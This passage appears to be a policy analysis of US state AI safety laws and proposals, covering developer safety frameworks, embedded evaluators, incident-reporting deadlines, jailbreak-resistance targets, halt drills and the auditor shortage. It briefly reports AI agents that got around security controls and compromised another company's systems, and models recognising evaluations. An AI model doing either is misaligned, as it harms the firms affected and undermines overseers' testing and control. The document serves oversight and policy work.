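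Most frameworks set capability thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, the developer usually starts by testing whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to give substantial help to someone making a weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum says the acceptable level of risk depends on how people will use the model and on the wider risks at the time. It says outside assessors can help confirm that a developer's tests work, but the developer chooses the threshold, the safeguards and the acceptable risk.

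### How a company can pass by promising little

Suppose a cautious developer promises that specialists will spend 500 hours attacking each new model before release, but runs short of time on one model and stops after 450. A rival promises only to "consider appropriate testing", and its managers consider testing at a meeting and decide against it. An auditor who checks each company against its own framework would have to report a breach by the cautious developer and none by the rival.

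The audit would also give a cautious developer a reason to promise less the next year. Before the California law took effect, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that nothing in SB 53 would stop a large company from announcing that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A company that regrets a promise can drop it by publishing a new version of its framework.

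The campaign group preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed, which required "reasonable" safety protocols. A reasonableness test lets a court reject a worthless promise, though companies cannot know in advance exactly what will satisfy it. New York later amended the Act to match California's template more closely, and it is doubtful how much of that requirement survived.

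*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 writers for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the case for starting with companies' own frameworks. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in ineffective methods, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and makes them disclose evidence about how well those practices work. Officials can check the claims and use the evidence to write better rules later. (One of the writers has since joined the California agency that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

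Public promises also put some pressure on developers, because customers and journalists can compare what each one has promised. SB 53 requires a developer to publish the new version of its framework, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change, so a developer that drops a test just before a release would have to explain why. If a promise is precise, the state can fine the developer for breaking it without first proving that the promise was necessary for safety.

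The first year offers mixed support for the argument that frameworks will generate evidence. California lawmakers have already proposed stricter rules, as the Carnegie writers would hope, but the proposal responded mainly to incidents that companies disclosed voluntarily. The sponsor's office says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the company Hugging Face, was serious enough to trigger SB 53's reporting duty. The law therefore may not have collected the evidence it was meant to.

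Legislators could discourage weak promises without deciding the right safety practice for every model. They could require a developer's framework to state what result would breach each promise. They could also require several months' notice before a weaker promise took effect, and keep the old promise in force for models already on sale. A developer could still promise only ten hours of testing, but if a rival had promised 500, readers could see the difference.

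### The proposal to put evaluators inside companies

California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. The bill is a proposal and may change considerably. It would have the state assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Large developers would be those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so the bill could cover a company with little revenue.

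The bill would also require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including ones to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Mowshowitz, who supports the bill but expects its technical faults to need fixing, notes in *RTFB* (2026) that it would lower the threshold for a covered model to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the present figure.

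Assigning evaluators would fix the main weakness of the Illinois design, which is that a developer can choose a lenient evaluator. Evaluators on site could also see decisions as they happen. For example, if managers cut short a safety test in June, an embedded evaluator could report it that month, while a yearly auditor may not learn of it until the following March, when the model has been on sale for nine months.

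Working alongside a company's staff for months could make an evaluator reluctant to criticise them, so the state would probably need to rotate evaluators between companies. Evaluators also need a standard to judge the company against. In the summary, the sponsor promises "substantive requirements" but gives no numerical limit on risk. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the related problem of how to get useful results from the access that major AI companies have already promised to outsiders. An evaluator who attends every meeting but runs no repeatable test may form a well-informed opinion that a company can easily dispute.

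Several employees of AI developers welcomed the bill, though they were not speaking for their employers. Mowshowitz quotes Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hopes Google will back the bill. Microsoft has called for government evaluation of advanced models and legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, called industry standards "a good first step" but not enough alone.

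### Why a limit on catastrophe is hard to enforce

A legislature could in theory require that each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe stay below one in 1,000 per year. But ten developers would have to operate for about 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that their average risk was below that limit, and their models would change many times in that period.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is quicker, but failing to find an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. If an auditor tries 20 times to get a model to complete a dangerous task and fails every time, the model's true success rate under that method could still be as high as 14%. Someone with better prompts, more time or additional software might also succeed where the auditor did not. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology,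 an American digital rights group, describes reliable evaluation as an unsolved technical problem. It adds that experts disagree about which risks matter most and cannot easily predict how people will use a model.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, much as Volkswagen's engines did. OpenAI's November 2026 safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra found more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. This makes a good test result less reassuring, though it does not prove that the model would behave worse in ordinary use. Repeating the test would not help if the model recognised it every time. Auditors could instead look at records of real use, or hide test tasks among ordinary ones.

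Because of these problems, a regulator probably could not enforce a limit on catastrophic risk itself. It could more easily enforce requirements that should make a catastrophe less likely or less severe, such as how fast a developer must report an incident, how well its safeguards must resist attack, and how quickly it must be able to stop a model.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

State laws already set deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours in California and also in Illinois, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). AB 1 would shorten California's limits to 24 hours and one hour, respectively.

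A reporting deadline is a process duty that an auditor can check by comparing the company's internal messages with the date of its report. Deciding what developers must report is harder. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model must be reported only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can be reportable without any injury, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The lawyer Goli Mahdavi told Newsweek that in the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of AI agents coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another company's systems. If that incident falls outside SB 53's definition, cutting the deadline from 15 days to one would not have produced a report. AB 1 would both shorten the deadline and widen the definition, and the wider definition is probably the more important change.

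Deadlines also normally run from when a company learns of an incident, which favours companies that do not look hard for them. An auditor could test how well a company detects incidents by staging 20 harmless ones over a year, such as an AI agent trying to reach a forbidden server, without telling the staff who monitor the agents. A law could then require the company to notice at least 18 of them within an hour. Unlike a reporting deadline, this would be an outcome target.

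### Safeguards under attack

A regulator could also limit how often attackers get past a model's safeguards. The auditor would assemble requests for dangerous help, have specialists disguise them, and count the harmful answers. The rule might allow one harmful answer in 1,000 attempts.

This sounds strict, but a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts works is

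1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker who finds a working method can reuse it. A better measure might be the effort needed to find a reusable method. The law could require that a team of five specialists with access to the model's internals fail to find one in 200 hours.

The result would still depend heavily on the team. A company that chose its own auditor could look for one with mediocre attackers, so the regulator would need to pick the specialists or test their skill on models with known weaknesses. Attack methods also improve, so a model that passed in January might fail in June. A developer could pass by making its model refuse almost everything, so the rule would also need to limit refusals of legitimate requests. If a developer publishes the model's weights, safeguards are much less effective because other people can remove them with further training.

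Such a target makes sense only for models that could do serious damage without safeguards. A law could borrow the structure of companies' own frameworks and apply the limit once a model crossed a capability threshold. The legislature or a regulator, rather than the developer, would set both the limit and the threshold. A regulator that doubted the capability tests could assume that any model above a certain size had crossed the threshold, though some harmless models would then be tested unnecessarily.

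### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Few safety claims by AI companies are as easy to check. An auditor could order halts at random times, without warning, and time each one. If 300 halts in a row met the limit, the auditor could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%.

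The regulator and the company would not have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. If the drills used real jobs, the model would have little opportunity to behave differently during them. Halting real work costs money, so a developer would reasonably want a cap on the number of drills. The auditor would also need to include the largest and most awkward jobs, because a company might easily meet the limit on small ones.

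However, halting is only the last step of a response. Suppose a company takes six hours to notice that its agents have broken into another firm's computers, half an hour to decide what to do and 35 seconds to stop them. The halt accounts for about 0.15% of the total time, so a faster halt would barely shorten the response. Stopping a model's output also cannot recover data it has already sent or shut down a stolen copy. A limit on the total time from the start of an incident to the halt would correspond much more closely to the harm, and an auditor could measure it in the same staged incidents that test detection.

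AB 1 would give this measure an obvious legal use. If the Office of Emergency Services can order a company to suspend a model, the state has a reason to require proof that the company can comply. The sponsor's summary does not include a limit on halting times, but the state could set one after a year of drills, when it knew how quickly several companies could halt their models.

Another Californian proposal, SB 27, would make developers publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power among risk mitigation, research and serving customers, subject to independent verification. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on the same day as AB 1. The state could require a minimum share for risk mitigation. An auditor could measure the total from computing records, but classifying the work would be contentious. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes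 it a better product, so a developer could count such a project as safety work. According to Mowshowitz, the OpenAI employee known as Roon likes AB 1 but worries about using shares of computing power as a measure. A minimum share would also regulate effort rather than results, so a company could meet it with useless research.

### Who would do the audits

Illinois needs auditors for AI developers by 2028. A July 2026 newspaper column, reprinted by CPA Practice Advisor as *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), argued that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) had found that firms were already selling assurance for AI, but that the field was fragmented and largely ad hoc.

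The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 for this reason. According to Citizen Portal, it called an early version "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. The Chamber warned that a registry without standards would lead to inconsistent audits and create distrust. The final law moved the start date from 2027 to 2029, a year after SB 813's criteria for expert auditors are due, which partly addresses the concern. But registration and designation are separate, so a firm will be able to register without meeting those criteria. Clients may not notice the difference, since a state registration number looks like an endorsement.

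The states' timetables are also poorly aligned. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, when California will have only just published its criteria and may not yet have a registry, so Illinois developers will probably choose auditors before any state has judged which ones are competent. Virginia is further behind. Its 2026 law only directs a commission to study how to license AI auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026).

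The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for the California laws, compares the new auditors to the large accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they approve. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. The collapse shows that auditors can suffer severely for failure, but Andersen presumably valued its reputation and still approved the accounts.

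The shortage may be less severe for Illinois than the critics suggest, because few companies train frontier models and earn more than $500 million a year. If there were ten, and each audit took a team of ten people, Illinois would need about 100 auditors, compared with the few hundred specialists already working full-time. Some of the work needs only ordinary audit skills, such as checking whether a company held the reviews it promised. But testing safeguards against skilled attackers requires specialists, and AB 1 would increase demand for them by placing them inside companies permanently.

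More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, criticises a White House deal on AI for what she considers a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her company would gain from an accreditation requirement, but the question applies to the Illinois law too. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose.

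More auditors would not necessarily mean better protection. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) sets out eight factors that assessment needs to be effective. It warns that badly designed assessment might overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than the public.

All three warnings apply to the state laws. An audit of a company's framework will miss any danger that the framework omits. The laws concentrate on catastrophes, so a model could discriminate against thousands of job applicants without the auditor having to mention it. SB 813 could also help a company that is sued over harm from its AI, because an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, and the company could show a favourable one to the jury.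 That is fair if the audit was demanding, but jurors might give far too much weight to an audit that only confirmed the company had kept a few modest promises.

Firms deciding whether to train auditors must also consider whether the state laws will last. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft with supporters in both parties, would for three years after passage override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had introduced it in Congress by early December 2026, and Newsweek discusses only its possible conflict with California's new proposals. But if Congress passed it in 2027 and courts read it broadly, it could suspend the Illinois audit requirement before any developer had undergone an audit.
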